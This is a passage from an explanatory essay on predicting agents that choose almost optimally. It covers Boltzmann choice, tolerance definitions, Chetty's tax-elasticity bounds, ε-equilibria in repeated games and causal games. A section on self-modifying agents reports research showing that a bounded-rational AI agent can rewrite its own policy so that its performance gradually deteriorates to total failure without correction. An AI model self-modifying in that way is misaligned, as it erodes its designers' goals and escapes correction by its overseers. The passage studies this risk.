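| Definition | d1 leads by at least 0.53 | d1 leads by at least 0.02 |
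|---|---|---|
| Threshold, λ = 0.05 | Never prescribes d0 | May always prescribe d0 |
| Expected regret, λ = 0.05 | Prescribes d0 at most 9% of the time | May always prescribe d0 |
| Boltzmann choice, β = 10 | Prescribes d0 at most 0.5% of the time | Prescribes d0 at most 45% of the time |

A Boltzmann agent also has a limited expected regret. Taking logarithms of the formula for P(a) gives u(a) = [ln P(a) + ln S]/β. Averaging both sides over the agent's choices gives

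average utility = (ln S − H)/β

where H = −Σ P(a) ln P(a) is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how spread out its choices are. S includes the term exp(βu(best)), so ln S is at least βu(best). H is largest when all n actions are equally likely, and it then equals ln(n). Together these give

expected regret ≤ ln(n)/β

For two treatments and β = 10, the limit is 0.069. The expected regret is 0.003 when d1 leads by 0.53 and 0.009 when it leads by 0.02. It is highest, at about 0.028, when the lead is about 0.13, because the agent rarely chooses the worse treatment when the lead is much larger and loses little by choosing it when the lead is much smaller.

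The bound depends on the number of actions because many unlikely mistakes add up. If d1 has 200 alternatives, each worse by 0.53, the agent takes each alternative about once in 400 choices, so together they account for about half of its choices.

The formula's predictions also depend on how the observer lists the actions. Suppose the pharmacy stocks d0 under two brand names and the observer counts these as separate actions. When d1 leads by 0.02, the predicted share of patients who get d0 rises from 45% to 62%, although the medicines have not changed. With a threshold, listing d0 twice doesn't change which medicines count as approximately optimal.

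Jarrett and colleagues include a variant that can avoid it. The agent starts from a default policy and is penalized for departing from it. It then chooses each action a with probability proportional to h(a) · exp(βu(a)), where h(a) is the probability of a under the default. If the default gives each medicine a probability of one half and divides d0's half between the brands, the predicted share of d0 returns to 45%. The variant can also represent habit. With β = 10, an agent that would prescribe d0 to 90% of patients by default still prescribes it to 4% of patients when d1 leads by 0.53, and to 88% when d1 leads by 0.02.

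Boltzmann choice is a reasonable model of an agent that misjudges utilities at random. It holds exactly if the agent's estimate of each utility contains an independent error from a particular Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Boltzmann choice is a poor model of an agent that makes the same mistake every time. For example, the person with ten seconds to factor 82,717 fails almost every time, however large the prize, but under the Boltzmann formula a large enough prize would make success nearly certain.

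A language model uses a formula of the same form to pick its next word. But the scores in that formula are not the expected utilities of the agent's actions, so we can't infer β from the "temperature" a developer sets for the model.

### Percentages and the units of utility

An agent may tolerate larger losses when more is at stake. For example, a purchasing agent that accepts any price up to 1% above the cheapest may overspend by £2 on a £200 order and by £20,000 on a £2 million order. An observer who saw only small orders and inferred a fixed slack of £2 would wrongly expect the agent to overspend by at most £2 on the large ones.

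Human perception roughly follows the Weber–Fechner law, under which people notice a change in a stimulus when the ratio of the new intensity to the old one exceeds a constant. Dziewulski builds this law into some of his examples and cites evidence that it also applies to how people perceive numbers and quantities, which matters for economic choices.

In a percentage definition, an action remains possible if its shortfall is at most some fraction r of the stake. The observer has to define the stake, and two obvious candidates work badly. The first is the best available utility. In the original environment at q = 0.4, the treatments have expected utilities of 0.54 and 0.44, so a 10% tolerance is 0.054, which excludes d0 because its shortfall is 0.10. Adding 1 to the utility of every outcome doesn't change the agent's preferences or this shortfall, but it raises the best utility to 1.54 and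 the tolerance to 0.154, so d0 becomes possible.

The other candidate for the stake is the difference in value between the best and worst available actions. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change it, but with two actions the worse one always falls short by 100% of the stake. Any tolerance below 100% would exclude d0 even if the treatments differed by one success in a million. Adding a useless third treatment that never succeeds would raise the stake at q = 0.4 from 0.10 to 0.54. A 20% tolerance would then rise from 0.02 to 0.108, which is enough to allow d0, because d0 falls short by 0.10. It is better to use a stake that doesn't depend on which actions are available, such as the size of an order or the value of a full recovery.

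A fixed λ also needs a unit. An observer can multiply all of an exact maximiser's utilities by 100 without changing the predicted choices. For an agent with slack, the observer must also multiply λ by 100 and divide β by 100 to keep the predictions the same. A statement such as "the agent's slack is 0.05" is therefore meaningless until the observer specifies what a utility difference of 1 represents.

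Bellot and colleagues put utility on a scale from 0 to 1, but the meaning of a given slack still depends on which outcomes are assigned 0 and 1. So far 0 has meant that the treatment fails. Suppose another observer assigns 0 to death, 0.95 to surviving without recovery and 1 to recovery, and neither treatment affects the risk of death. The difference between success and failure shrinks to 0.05, so d1's guaranteed lead shrinks from 0.53 to 0.0265. A slack of 0.05 on the old scale corresponds to 0.0025 on the new one. If the observer still uses 0.05, they will wrongly conclude that the agent might choose d0.

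### Why continuous choices are harder to predict

The treatments are separate options with a definite gap between them. An agent that chooses a dose, a price or a number of hours can also choose a value very close to the best one, and it usually loses very little by doing so.

Let x\* be the best value. At a smooth maximum the slope of utility is zero, so for small deviations the loss depends on the curvature k (how quickly the slope changes):

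loss ≈ (k/2) · (x − x\*)²

Setting the loss equal to λ gives the largest deviation that a threshold allows:

|x − x\*| ≤ √(2λ/k)

Suppose the best dose is 1 mg and a dose of x mg has utility 0.9 − (x − 1)². Then k = 2. If the agent accepts a loss of up to 0.01, it may choose any dose within √0.01 = 0.1 mg of the best, from 0.9 to 1.1 mg. A loss of just over 1% of the best utility therefore leaves an observer uncertain about the dose by 10% either way. That uncertainty would be halved if the agent accepted only a quarter of the loss.

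Economists call a loss of this kind *second-order* because it grows with the square of the deviation. A *first-order* loss grows in proportion to the deviation. First-order losses occur when the best permitted dose is the maximum and a higher dose would be better still. If utility rises by 0.5 per mg up to the limit, a slack of 0.01 allows a deviation of only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 mg.

The other definitions give similar results. An agent whose expected regret is at most 0.01 can occasionally choose doses far from 1 mg, but its root-mean-square deviation is also at most 0.1 mg. This is a kind of average that gives extra weight to large deviations. A Boltzmann agent's doses follow a bell curve around 1 mg with standard deviation 1/√(βk), which is 0.22 mg at β = 10. Its average loss is 1/(2β), or 0.05, whatever the curvature. The bound ln(n)/β is uninformative here because the number of possible doses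 is infinite.

An observer can still make a firm prediction by asking a coarser question. Under the threshold definition with λ = 0.01, the agent's exact dose is uncertain, but it will not give 1.5 mg, because that would incur a loss of 0.25.

In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen published "Can Small Deviations from Rationality Make Significant Differences to Economic Equilibria?", an early work on *near-rationality*, the study of people who choose almost but not quite optimally. The square-root rule helps explain how the answer can be yes. Even if each person loses almost nothing by choosing a somewhat different quantity, the total across the economy can differ noticeably from what exact maximisers would choose.

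Cochrane (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Tests of the Intertemporal Allocation of Consumption*, calculated such losses for a standard theory of saving, in which people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. In the settings that economists had used to test the theory on national data, a consumer who instead spent each period's income as it arrived would typically lose less than $1 per quarter. Data that seemed to refute the theory might therefore only reflect small costs that it left out. Cochrane proposed treating the range of behaviour with trivial utility losses as the "economic standard errors" of a model's predictions, by analogy with the statistical standard errors used for sampling noise.

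### How much people work when taxes change

Chetty (2012), in *Bounds on Elasticities With Optimization Frictions*, turned this idea into formulas and applied them to work and taxes. The formulas concern an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one thing divided by the percentage change in another. If take-home pay per hour rises by 10% and people work 3% more hours, the elasticity is 0.3. Chetty studies the response to the change in pay alone, after compensating people for the change in their income.

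Chetty distinguishes the *structural elasticity* ε, which describes how people would respond if they adjusted perfectly, from the *observed elasticity* ε̂, which researchers measure. The two may differ because changing jobs is costly, people misunderstand their taxes, or they stick to their habits. Chetty assumes only that the resulting choices are good enough, on average, by the standard of the frictionless model, so he doesn't model each of these frictions separately.

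His condition combines a percentage with an average. For each person i who buys a quantity xᵢ of some good, take the money value of the loss from not buying the best quantity, and divide it by what the person would have spent on the best quantity. The average of these fractions must not exceed δ:

(1/N) · Σ (lossᵢ / optimal spendingᵢ) ≤ δ

For decisions about work, the loss is measured as a share of take-home earnings. Chetty calls all the patterns of behaviour that satisfy the condition a *δ class of models*. The class includes people who pay a fixed cost whenever they change their behaviour, provided that the cost averages no more than δ/2 of spending. Someone who dislikes their current choice could switch to the best one and switch back a period later, so they never accept a loss of more than twice the switching cost. The value of δ also depends on the length of a period, because a given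 switching cost is twelve times as large a share of monthly spending as of annual spending.

The square-root rule then limits how far average demand can be from the optimum. In Chetty's model, a deviation in the logarithm of quantity costs a fraction (log x − log x\*)²/(2ε) of spending, so the curvature is k = 1/ε and

|log x − log x\*| ≤ √(2εδ)

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, demand may be about 14% above or below the best level. The curvature and the elasticity are linked because both reflect how much people care about the exact quantity. Somebody who needs a fixed dose of an essential medicine would lose a lot by taking any other dose, so they barely respond to the medicine's price.

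To find what an observed response reveals about ε, Chetty considers the worst case. Suppose the price rises by Δlog p, measured in logarithms, so that 0.2 is a rise of roughly 20%. Demand should fall by ε · Δlog p. But people might have started at the bottom of their permitted range and ended at the top, which hides part of the fall, or the other way round, which exaggerates it. The observed elasticity therefore lies between these limits:

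ε̂ = ε ± 2√(2εδ) / Δlog p

Moving ε to the left and squaring gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are Chetty's Proposition 1:

ε = ε̂ + [4δ/(Δlog p)²] · (1 ± ρ), where ρ = √(1 + ε̂(Δlog p)²/(2δ))

The minus sign gives the lowest structural elasticity that fits the observation and the plus sign gives the highest.

If the observed elasticity is 0.2, the price change is 0.2 and δ = 1%, then 4δ/(Δlog p)² equals 1 and ρ is 1.18, so ε could lie anywhere between 0.02 and 2.38. If the same elasticity comes from a price change of 0.4, the range shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.85. A few large price changes are therefore more informative than many small ones. The range extends further above the observed elasticity than below it because a larger ε also allows larger deviations. Its lower end is above zero whenever ε̂ is, so a positive observed response shows that people care about the price,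 however large the frictions.

A response of zero is harder to interpret. People who ignore a price change lose a fraction ½ε(Δlog p)² of spending, and Chetty shows that a response of zero is possible only if this fraction is at most 4δ. The limit is 4δ because people may start on one side of the optimum, with a loss of δ, and end up equally far on the other side of the new optimum. The optimum has then moved by twice the permitted deviation, and doubling a deviation quadruples the loss.

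The same formulas can also be used to predict behaviour from preferences. If ε is 0.33 and take-home pay per hour rises by 0.2 in logarithms, exact maximisers would increase their hours by 6.6%. With frictions of 1%, hours could change by anything from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 23%, again in logarithms. So even an observer who knows people's preferences exactly can't predict whether they will work more or less. Hours are certain to increase only if pay rises by more than about 64%.

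### Whether to work at all

The decision whether to take a job is much easier to predict. For most people one option is clearly better, and choosing the other would cost far more than they tolerate. Only those who are nearly indifferent might go either way. Chetty assumes that people's tolerance for loss is unrelated to how much they value working. The share of people who could go either way is then proportional to δ, and if θ is the share who work and η is the structural elasticity of that share,

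|log θ − log θ\*| ≤ ηδ

With η = 1 and δ = 1%, the share of people who work may differ from the optimum by 1%, compared with 14% for hours. The bounds on η are also much tighter, running from η̂/(1 + r) to η̂/(1 − r), where η̂ is the observed elasticity and r = 2δ/Δlog p. With δ = 1%, an observed elasticity of 0.2 after a change of 0.2 in log p puts η between 0.18 and 0.22. If r is 1 or more, η has no upper bound, because a large group of nearly indifferent people might not have responded.

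Predictions about employment are correspondingly precise. If η is 0.25 and the log of the reward for working rises by 0.2, exact maximisers would raise employment by 5%. With frictions of 1%, the increase could be anywhere between 4.5% and 5.5%.

For example, between 1993 and 1996 the US government expanded the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. Chetty considers a single parent of two who could earn $5,000 a year. A parent who had been indifferent about working before the change would gain roughly $1,000 a year, or 18% of net income, by taking a job. A parent already earning $5,000 would receive the extra money without doing anything, and would gain only about $50 more by adjusting their hours to the new rates. Most researchers who studied such expansions found that more people took jobs but existing workers hardly changed their hours.

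The Tax Reform Act of 1986 shows the same difficulty with working hours at a higher income. On Chetty's figures, which assume ε = 0.5, a person earning $100,000 would have needed to earn another $13,000 before tax to reach the new optimum. Net of the extra effort, this would have gained them only $1,000 a year, which could easily be too little to justify the trouble of finding the work. Someone earning $200,000 would have lost $4,500 a year by ignoring the reform. Researchers detected short-run responses only among top earners.

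Other features of the tax system fit the same pattern. A *kink* is an income at which the tax rate on each extra dollar jumps. Exact maximisers would often earn exactly that amount, but employees in the data don't cluster there, and they would typically gain less than 1% of consumption by doing so. Self-employed people do cluster at one kink, where the tax credit reaches its maximum. They can get there by misreporting their income, which brings a first-order gain. People also respond strongly to *notches*, where earning one more dollar makes them lose a whole benefit, such as eligibility for public health insurance.

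### Fifteen estimates of one elasticity

Economists' estimates of how taxes affect hours or taxable income disagree, often by more than sampling error can explain. Chetty collected fifteen that cover a wide range of workers. He computed the range of ε that each one permits and took the overlap, which runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. The result depends on how much friction he allows:

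| Average loss, as a share of take-home earnings (δ) | Structural elasticities that fit all fifteen estimates |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | None |
| 0.5% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.28 to 0.54 |
| 5% | 0.15 to 1.23 |

If people lose less than 0.5% of their earnings on average, no single elasticity can account for all the estimates. At 0.5%, the ranges meet at a single point, 0.33, which is Chetty's preferred estimate. It is a weighted average of the two observed elasticities that set the limits, with more weight on the one from the larger tax change. The average of the observed elasticities is only 0.15.

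The 0.5% figure is the smallest friction that reconciles the estimates, and the true friction may be larger. This minimum approaches the true value only if researchers observe people in sufficiently varied circumstances. For the main results Chetty uses 1%, which he calls a plausible benchmark but does not measure. With 1% friction, allowing for sampling error widens the range only slightly, from 0.28–0.54 to 0.23–0.61, so uncertainty about how people choose matters more here than sample size.

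Small frictions can reconcile the estimates. This doesn't prove that frictions caused the disagreement, but there is some further evidence that they did. The highest of the fifteen estimates come from the largest tax changes, a year without income tax in Iceland and a major Swedish reform in 1991. If frictions were hiding people's responses, the responses should show when tax changes are large.

Estimates of how taxes affect the decision to work also vary, but frictions could explain that variation only if the average loss were 18%. Chetty concludes that the groups in those studies really differ in how they respond. Low-income single mothers, for example, may respond more than others. Groups may also differ in how taxes affect their hours, but 1% frictions would be enough to hide this.

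His calculation for hours assumes all the groups share one structural elasticity and each study measured its own observed elasticity without bias. It also assumes the frictionless model is correct, but that model leaves out limits on borrowing, uncertainty about the future, and the skills people gain by working. If any of these affects how much people want to work, the true elasticity may lie outside the calculated range, and a larger δ would not reliably correct for the omission.

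## Predicting long plans and agents that respond to one another

So far the treatment agent has made one choice at a time, and its choice for one patient has not affected the next. Many AI agents carry out plans of dozens or hundreds of steps, often alongside other agents. A slack that hardly affects predictions of a single choice can make behavior in these settings much harder to predict.

### How small losses add up

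Suppose again that d1 succeeds with probability 0.9, d2 with 0.85 and d0 with 0.2. The agent treats 20 patients in turn, with a slack of 0.05 each time. It may give all of them d2, which leads to 20 × 0.05 = 1 fewer success on average than giving them all d1. In general, an agent with slack λ at each of T steps may lose up to Tλ in total.

The same limit holds when one step affects the next, as long as the observer measures each step's loss in the right way. Let V(s) be the highest expected total utility that the agent could still obtain from situation s. If an action yields utility u and leads to situation s′, the loss at that step is the average value of

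V(s) − [u + V(s′)]

When we add these losses over the whole plan, the V(s′) of each step cancels the V(s) of the next, leaving the best attainable total minus the total the agent obtains. The agent's regret over the whole plan, judged by its own world model, therefore equals the sum of its losses at each step. The agent doesn't have to make up for earlier losses, because we compare its choice at each step only with the options still open. To guarantee a total loss of at most 0.1 over 100 steps, the slack at each step would have to be 0.001.

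Models of long-running agents often give less weight to later rewards. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward counts γ times as much for each step of delay. The largest total loss is then

λ + γλ + γ²λ + … = λ/(1 − γ)

even if the plan never ends. For λ = 0.05 this is 1 when γ = 0.95 and 5 when γ = 0.99.

The number of possible plans grows much faster than the loss. If m actions remain at every step, there are m^T plans, so two acceptable treatments and 20 patients allow just over a million sequences. An observer has almost no chance of guessing the right sequence, but can still predict that no patient will get d0 and that between 17 and 18 patients will recover on average.

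Even an exact maximiser may have many equally good plans. A delivery robot that has to go ten blocks east and ten blocks north can choose from 184,756 shortest routes. We can't predict which streets it will use, but we can predict how far it will travel and that it will never head west. If the robot accepts slightly longer routes, it may reach junctions that an exact maximiser would never visit, and we then have to predict what it will do there as well.

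### Slack over a whole policy

An observer may know only that the agent's loss, averaged over every situation that might arise, is at most λ. A loss of L in a situation of probability p adds pL to that average. The agent may therefore do anything at all in that situation as long as

pL ≤ λ

Suppose 1% of patients have an allergy that stops d1 from working, while d2 still succeeds for them with probability 0.85. An agent that gives d1 to everyone loses 0.85 for each allergic patient, but only 0.01 × 0.85 = 0.0085 per patient on average. A slack of 0.02 allows this if it applies to the policy as a whole, but not if it applies to each choice, because 0.85 is far above 0.02.

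With p = 0.01 and λ = 0.02, the agent may lose up to 0.02/0.01 = 2 in the rare situation. On a scale where failure is 0 and recovery is 1, no choice can lose more than 1, so the observer can't rule out any action for allergic patients. Higher stakes help only partly. If d1 kills allergic patients and the agent counts a death as −10, giving an allergic patient d1 loses 10.85. The agent may still give d1 to up to 0.02/(0.01 × 10.85), or about 18%, of allergic patients.

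The agent can't fail in every rare situation at once. If there are 100 situations, each with probability 0.01, its losses add up to at most 2, so it might fail completely in any two of them. The observer doesn't know which two, so they can't rule out failure in any particular situation. A developer who has shown that an agent performs well on average has therefore shown very little about how it will act in an emergency that occurs in one case in a thousand.

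Discounting has a similar effect on events in the distant future. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, give an example with a single agent that decides in each period whether to continue or stop. Continuing has a payoff of 0, and stopping has a payoff of −1 and ends the process. The best plan is never to stop. But with a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 1 after 38 periods counts as a loss of only 0.9³⁸ ≈ 0.018 at the start. An agent with a slack of 0.02 accepts any plan whose payoff, judged from the start, is within 0.02 of the best, so it may plan to continue for 38 periods and then stop.

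Mailath and colleagues call this an *ex ante* standard, because it discounts every possible improvement back to the beginning. Under their *contemporaneous* standard, the observer measures how far the rest of the plan falls short at the moment when the agent could change course. An agent that meets this standard with any slack below 1 will never stop. To predict what an agent will do in period 38, an observer therefore needs a limit on its slack in that period.

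### Agents that can modify themselves

Software agents may be able to change how they make later choices, for example by rewriting their own code or by influencing the people who develop their successors. In 2016 Tom Everitt and co-authors proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, found that this result no longer holds when the agent chooses only approximately optimally.

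In their model, the agent receives an observation after each action and a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. With discount factor γ, the largest possible total is 1/(1 − γ). Each action specifies what the agent does in the world and which policy will choose its next action. The agent may keep its current policy or name a different one. Switching doesn't itself add or subtract utility, so it affects the total only through what the new policy does.

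An *ε-optimiser* is an agent whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best, so ε is a slack on everything that follows. The theorem assumes only that the agent is an ε-optimiser at step 1. Suppose that by step t it has adopted a policy that loses δ on average from then on. Seen from step 1, this loss is worth γ^(t−1) · δ, which can't exceed ε. The loss also can't exceed the largest possible total, so

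δ ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

The first term grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent may lose 1% of the largest possible total at step 1, 8% at step 21, 68% at step 41, and all of it from step 45 onward.

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0. At each step a new policy replaces the previous one, and every policy takes the action worth 1 for the first 44 steps and the action worth 0 from step 45 on. Measured at step 1, the zeros reduce the agent's value by just under 0.1, which is within its slack.

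The limit on δ is an average over situations, and in a rare situation the agent can make a serious mistake much sooner. In an example adapted from the same paper, an unusual observation arrives after step 1 with probability 0.01, and the agent's next action determines whether it earns 1 or 0 at every step from then on. At step 1, the agent might adopt a policy of choosing the wrong action after the unusual observation. If that observation arrives, the agent loses 9 out of a possible 10, but the expected loss calculated at step 1 is only 0.09.

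Self-modification may explain only part of this deterioration, since a single fixed policy that counted the steps could also take the good action 44 times and then stop. The deterioration is possible because the agent has to be within 0.1 of the best only as measured from the start. If it had to be within 0.1 at every step, it could never lose more than 0.1 from that step on, with or without self-modification. But self-modification does give a reason to expect the weaker requirement. The agent judges a successor from its present position, and nothing then requires the successor to meet the original standard when it later acts.

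Tětek and colleagues also study agents that maximise exactly but have slightly wrong utilities, beliefs or discount factors. These errors don't compound, because such an agent can pass control only to a new policy that is optimal by the same slightly wrong standard. If the utility at each step is wrong by at most ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time.

These are worst cases, and the paper does not claim that typical agents will deteriorate so badly. In them, the agent can adopt almost any policy at any time, and no human operator corrects it. Whether the result is alarming also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care less about later years, the loss is only ε by their own standard. If they added a discount factor because planning far ahead takes too much computation, they may get an agent that works well for a while and then fails. Heavier discounting makes the agent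 deteriorate faster.

### Approximate equilibrium

When several agents interact, the expected utility of an action depends on what the others do. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no agent can gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In an *ε-equilibrium*, no agent can gain more than ε by doing so. Both definitions limit each agent's slack and also assume that it correctly anticipates how the others will act.

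The *prisoner's dilemma* is a standard example. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

If two exact maximisers both know they will play T rounds, they defect in the last round because their choices there can't affect later rounds. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. We would therefore predict that they defect in every round, even if T is 1,000.

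Suppose instead that both agents follow a *trigger strategy*, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects until the end. An agent that defects first, with n rounds left after the current one, gains 5 − 3 = 2 immediately and then loses 3 − 1 = 2 in each of those n rounds, for a net gain of 2 − 2n. The best deviation is to defect only in the last round, where n = 0, for a gain of 2. Averaged over a game of T rounds, this is 2/T per round, which is 0.05 when T = 40. Cooperation in all 40 rounds is therefore an ε-equilibrium for agents with a slack of 0.05 per round, judged over the whole game.

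Defection throughout is still an ε-equilibrium, and so is cooperation for any number of rounds followed by defection until the end. An observer who knows the payoffs, the length of the game and the slack therefore can't tell whether each agent will earn 40 points or 120. The slack lets each agent earn at most 2 points less over the whole game than its best response to the other would, but it doesn't limit how far the two together can move from the exact prediction. By contrast, a single agent's total utility could be at most 2 below the best.

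Roy Radner introduced this argument in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (Radner, 1980). In his model, competing firms repeatedly decide how much to produce and are satisfied to get close to their best responses. If the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, a cartel can survive for any given length of time in some ε-equilibria. If the number of firms is large relative to the industry's lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to ordinary competition. Slack therefore weakens predictions most when a few agents deal with each other for a long time.

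Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, extended the approach to relationships like that between an employer and an employee. He showed that, for any positive ε, an ε-equilibrium can support an efficient arrangement that both sides prefer to the single-period equilibrium, if the relationship lasts for enough periods.

### When the agents judge their losses

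Cooperation in the 40-round game depends on averaging the gain from defection over all 40 rounds. By the last round, an agent may no longer care about that average. It can get 5 points by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, and a slack of 0.05 for that choice is too small to make it give up the extra 2 points. If both agents apply such a slack afresh in every round and do not randomise, cooperation unravels just as it does for exact maximisers.

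Radner also considered an intermediate rule, which Mailath and colleagues describe. In each round, the agent considers its average payoff over the remaining rounds. Early in a long game, many rounds remain, so a gain of 2 changes the average little. An agent with a slack of 0.05 will forgo the gain only if at least 40 rounds remain, including the current one. The table shows how long two agents with trigger strategies can cooperate if they plan to defect after a certain round.

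| How the slack of 0.05 applies | Longest cooperation in a 40-round game | Longest cooperation in a 100-round game |
|---|---|---|
| To the average over the whole game, judged at the start | 40 rounds | 100 rounds |
| To the average over the remaining rounds, judged in each round | 1 round | 61 rounds |
| To the total over the remaining rounds, judged in each round | None | None |

An observer who reports only that two agents have a slack of 0.05 therefore leaves out the most important fact here, which is when the agents judge that slack. Mailath and colleagues give another reason to prefer the contemporaneous standard. They prove that policies without randomisation meet it if and only if they form an exact equilibrium, after every possible history, of some game with nearly the same payoffs. Agents with this kind of slack are therefore hard to distinguish from exact maximisers whose utilities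 differ slightly from what the observer assumed. Agents that judge their slack from the start can behave in ways that no small change in the payoffs would explain.

Discounting also makes the last round look less important from the start. Parilina, Pisareva and Zaccour (2026), in *Approximate perfect equilibria in finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with asymmetric players*, calculate how much slack cooperation then needs. Let a be the payoff from mutual cooperation, b the payoff from defecting alone, and ρ the discount factor. Judged from the start, the slack on the total must be at least

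ρ^(T−1) · (b − a)

With payoffs of a = 3 and b = 5 and a discount factor of ρ = 0.9, the difference between the two payoffs in the last round, discounted to the first round, is 0.27 for a 20-round game and 0.033 for a 40-round game. Judged in the last round itself, the difference is b − a = 2, however long the game is.

If the agents differ, cooperation needs slack at least as large as the larger of their values for this expression. In one of the paper's examples, a game lasts 20 rounds and either player can gain 5 by defecting alone. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 needs a slack of about 0.675, while a player with a discount factor of 0.45 needs almost none. Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it makes cooperation harder, because at the start of the game a patient player gives more weight to what it could gain by defecting in the last round.

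Parilina and colleagues obtain these results for a more forgiving strategy than the trigger. After the first defection, both players defect for a limited number of rounds and then cooperate again, and only a second defection ends cooperation permanently. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one round of punishment is enough to cancel the gain from an early defection if neither player discounts future payoffs, and two rounds are enough at ρ = 0.9.

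An observer needs to know which of these strategies the agents use to predict how they will respond to an intervention. Two agents with trigger strategies behave exactly like two forgiving agents as long as both cooperate. But if a software fault makes one agent defect in round 10 of 40, trigger agents will defect for the remaining 30 rounds, while forgiving agents will soon cooperate again. The observer can't tell which will happen from the first nine rounds or from the size of the slack.

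In laboratory experiments, people usually cooperate for at least part of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. This is consistent with slack but doesn't establish it. David Kreps and his co-authors showed in 1982 that exact maximisers may also cooperate until the last few rounds if there is a small chance that one player simply copies the other's previous move. Limits on the players' memory can have a similar effect.

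### Quantal response equilibrium

An ε-equilibrium gives a set of possible outcomes but not their probabilities. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed *quantal response equilibrium*, which does give probabilities. In its most common form, every agent follows Boltzmann choice, with expected utilities that take the other agents' mistakes into account, so the agents' choice probabilities must be consistent with one another.

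In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, let x be the probability that each agent defects. Defection gains 1 if the other agent defects and 2 if it cooperates, so its average advantage is x + 2(1 − x) = 2 − x. The Boltzmann formula then requires

x = 1/(1 + exp(−β(2 − x)))

At β = 2 the solution is x ≈ 0.90. An agent facing a 90% chance of defection gains 1.1 by defecting, so the odds in favour of defection are exp(2 × 1.1), or about 9 to 1, which gives 90% again. At β = 5 the solution is about 99%, and it approaches the exact prediction as β grows further.

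A quantal response equilibrium is also an ε-equilibrium, because each agent's expected regret, given how the others choose, is at most ln(n)/β for n actions. This limit follows from the same calculation as for a single Boltzmann agent. With two actions and β = 2, the limit is 0.35. The actual regret is 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11, the probability of choosing the worse action times the payoff lost by choosing it.

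The equilibrium also accounts for how one agent's mistakes can change what is best for another. Suppose the treatment agent prescribes d1 or d0, whose success rates differ by 0.53, and a second AI system decides whether to check each prescription. Checking catches every error but carries a penalty of 0.02. If the first agent were an exact maximiser, checking would not be worthwhile. At β = 10 it makes a mistake in 0.5% of cases, which lowers the expected success rate by 0.003 per patient, so checking is still not worthwhile. At β = 5 the error rate is 6.6% and the expected loss is 0.035, so the second system should check every time. An observer who treats the first agent as exact will then predict the wrong action for the second, even if the second maximises exactly.

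This approach shares the limits of Boltzmann choice and also assumes that every agent knows the others' error rates. Games where the agents mainly need to coordinate, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, may have several quantal response equilibria, and the observer again has to allow for all of them.

### Bounded rationality in causal games

A causal model can include any of these ways of choosing. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops *causal games*, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decision and utility nodes. A decision node starts without a probability distribution because the distribution depends on how the agent decides to act.

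Hammond and colleagues then add a second layer of nodes. Each decision gets a node for its *decision rule*, which specifies how the agent will choose given what it sees. Every other variable gets a node for the probabilities that govern it. Arrows into a decision-rule node show what the agent takes into account when choosing a rule, such as a treatment's success rate or another agent's rule. These arrows can form a loop because two agents may each respond to the other.

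A *rationality relation* specifies the decision rules, always at least one, that an agent might adopt for each setting of the nodes it takes into account. For exact maximisers, the relation contains only the rules with the highest expected utility. Hammond and colleagues note that agents may instead be satisficers, for example because finding the best rule takes too much computation, and that this leads to approximate equilibria. The relation then contains every rule whose expected utility is within ε of the highest. For Boltzmann choice, it contains only the rule given by the Boltzmann formula. Different agents in the same game can have different relations.

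A combination of decision rules is a *rational outcome* if each rule is one that its agent's relation allows, given all the others. When each agent makes one decision and maximises exactly, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. With a slack of ε, they are the ε-equilibria. Each rational outcome gives a full probability distribution over the variables in the game, so a causal game usually yields a set of predictions. An observer can ask whether a claim is true in every rational outcome. Increasing the slack can only add outcomes, so it may stop a claim from being true in all of them but can never make it so.

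The framework also covers agents that change their policies in response to an intervention. In a 30-round prisoner's dilemma with a slack of 0.05 per round, judged over the whole game, cooperation in every round is not an ε-equilibrium, because defecting in the last round gains an average of 2/30 ≈ 0.067 per round. Suppose a regulator fines an agent 1 point whenever it defects alone, which reduces that payoff from 5 to 4. If the agents learn of the fine before they settle on their policies, the gain from a final defection falls to 1/30 ≈ 0.033, and full cooperation becomes a rational outcome, though defection throughout remains one too. The observer can therefore predict that the fine makes full cooperation possible, but not that the agents will cooperate. If the agents learn of the fine only after they have fixed their policies, it changes their payoffs but not their actions.

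## Measuring an agent's slack

All of these predictions require a value for the agent's slack. Estimating it from the agent's behaviour means calculating how far each choice falls short of the best available. This calculation requires the agent's own world model and utility, and behaviour alone does not reveal either of them.

Two trivial explanations fit any record of an agent's actions. One is that the agent has a slack of 1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, which allows any action. The other is that the agent values all outcomes equally, so every action is optimal even if its slack is zero. Dziewulski notes that economists avoid such explanations by adding an assumption that does not come from the data, such as that people prefer more of a good to less.

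### Separating goals from mistakes

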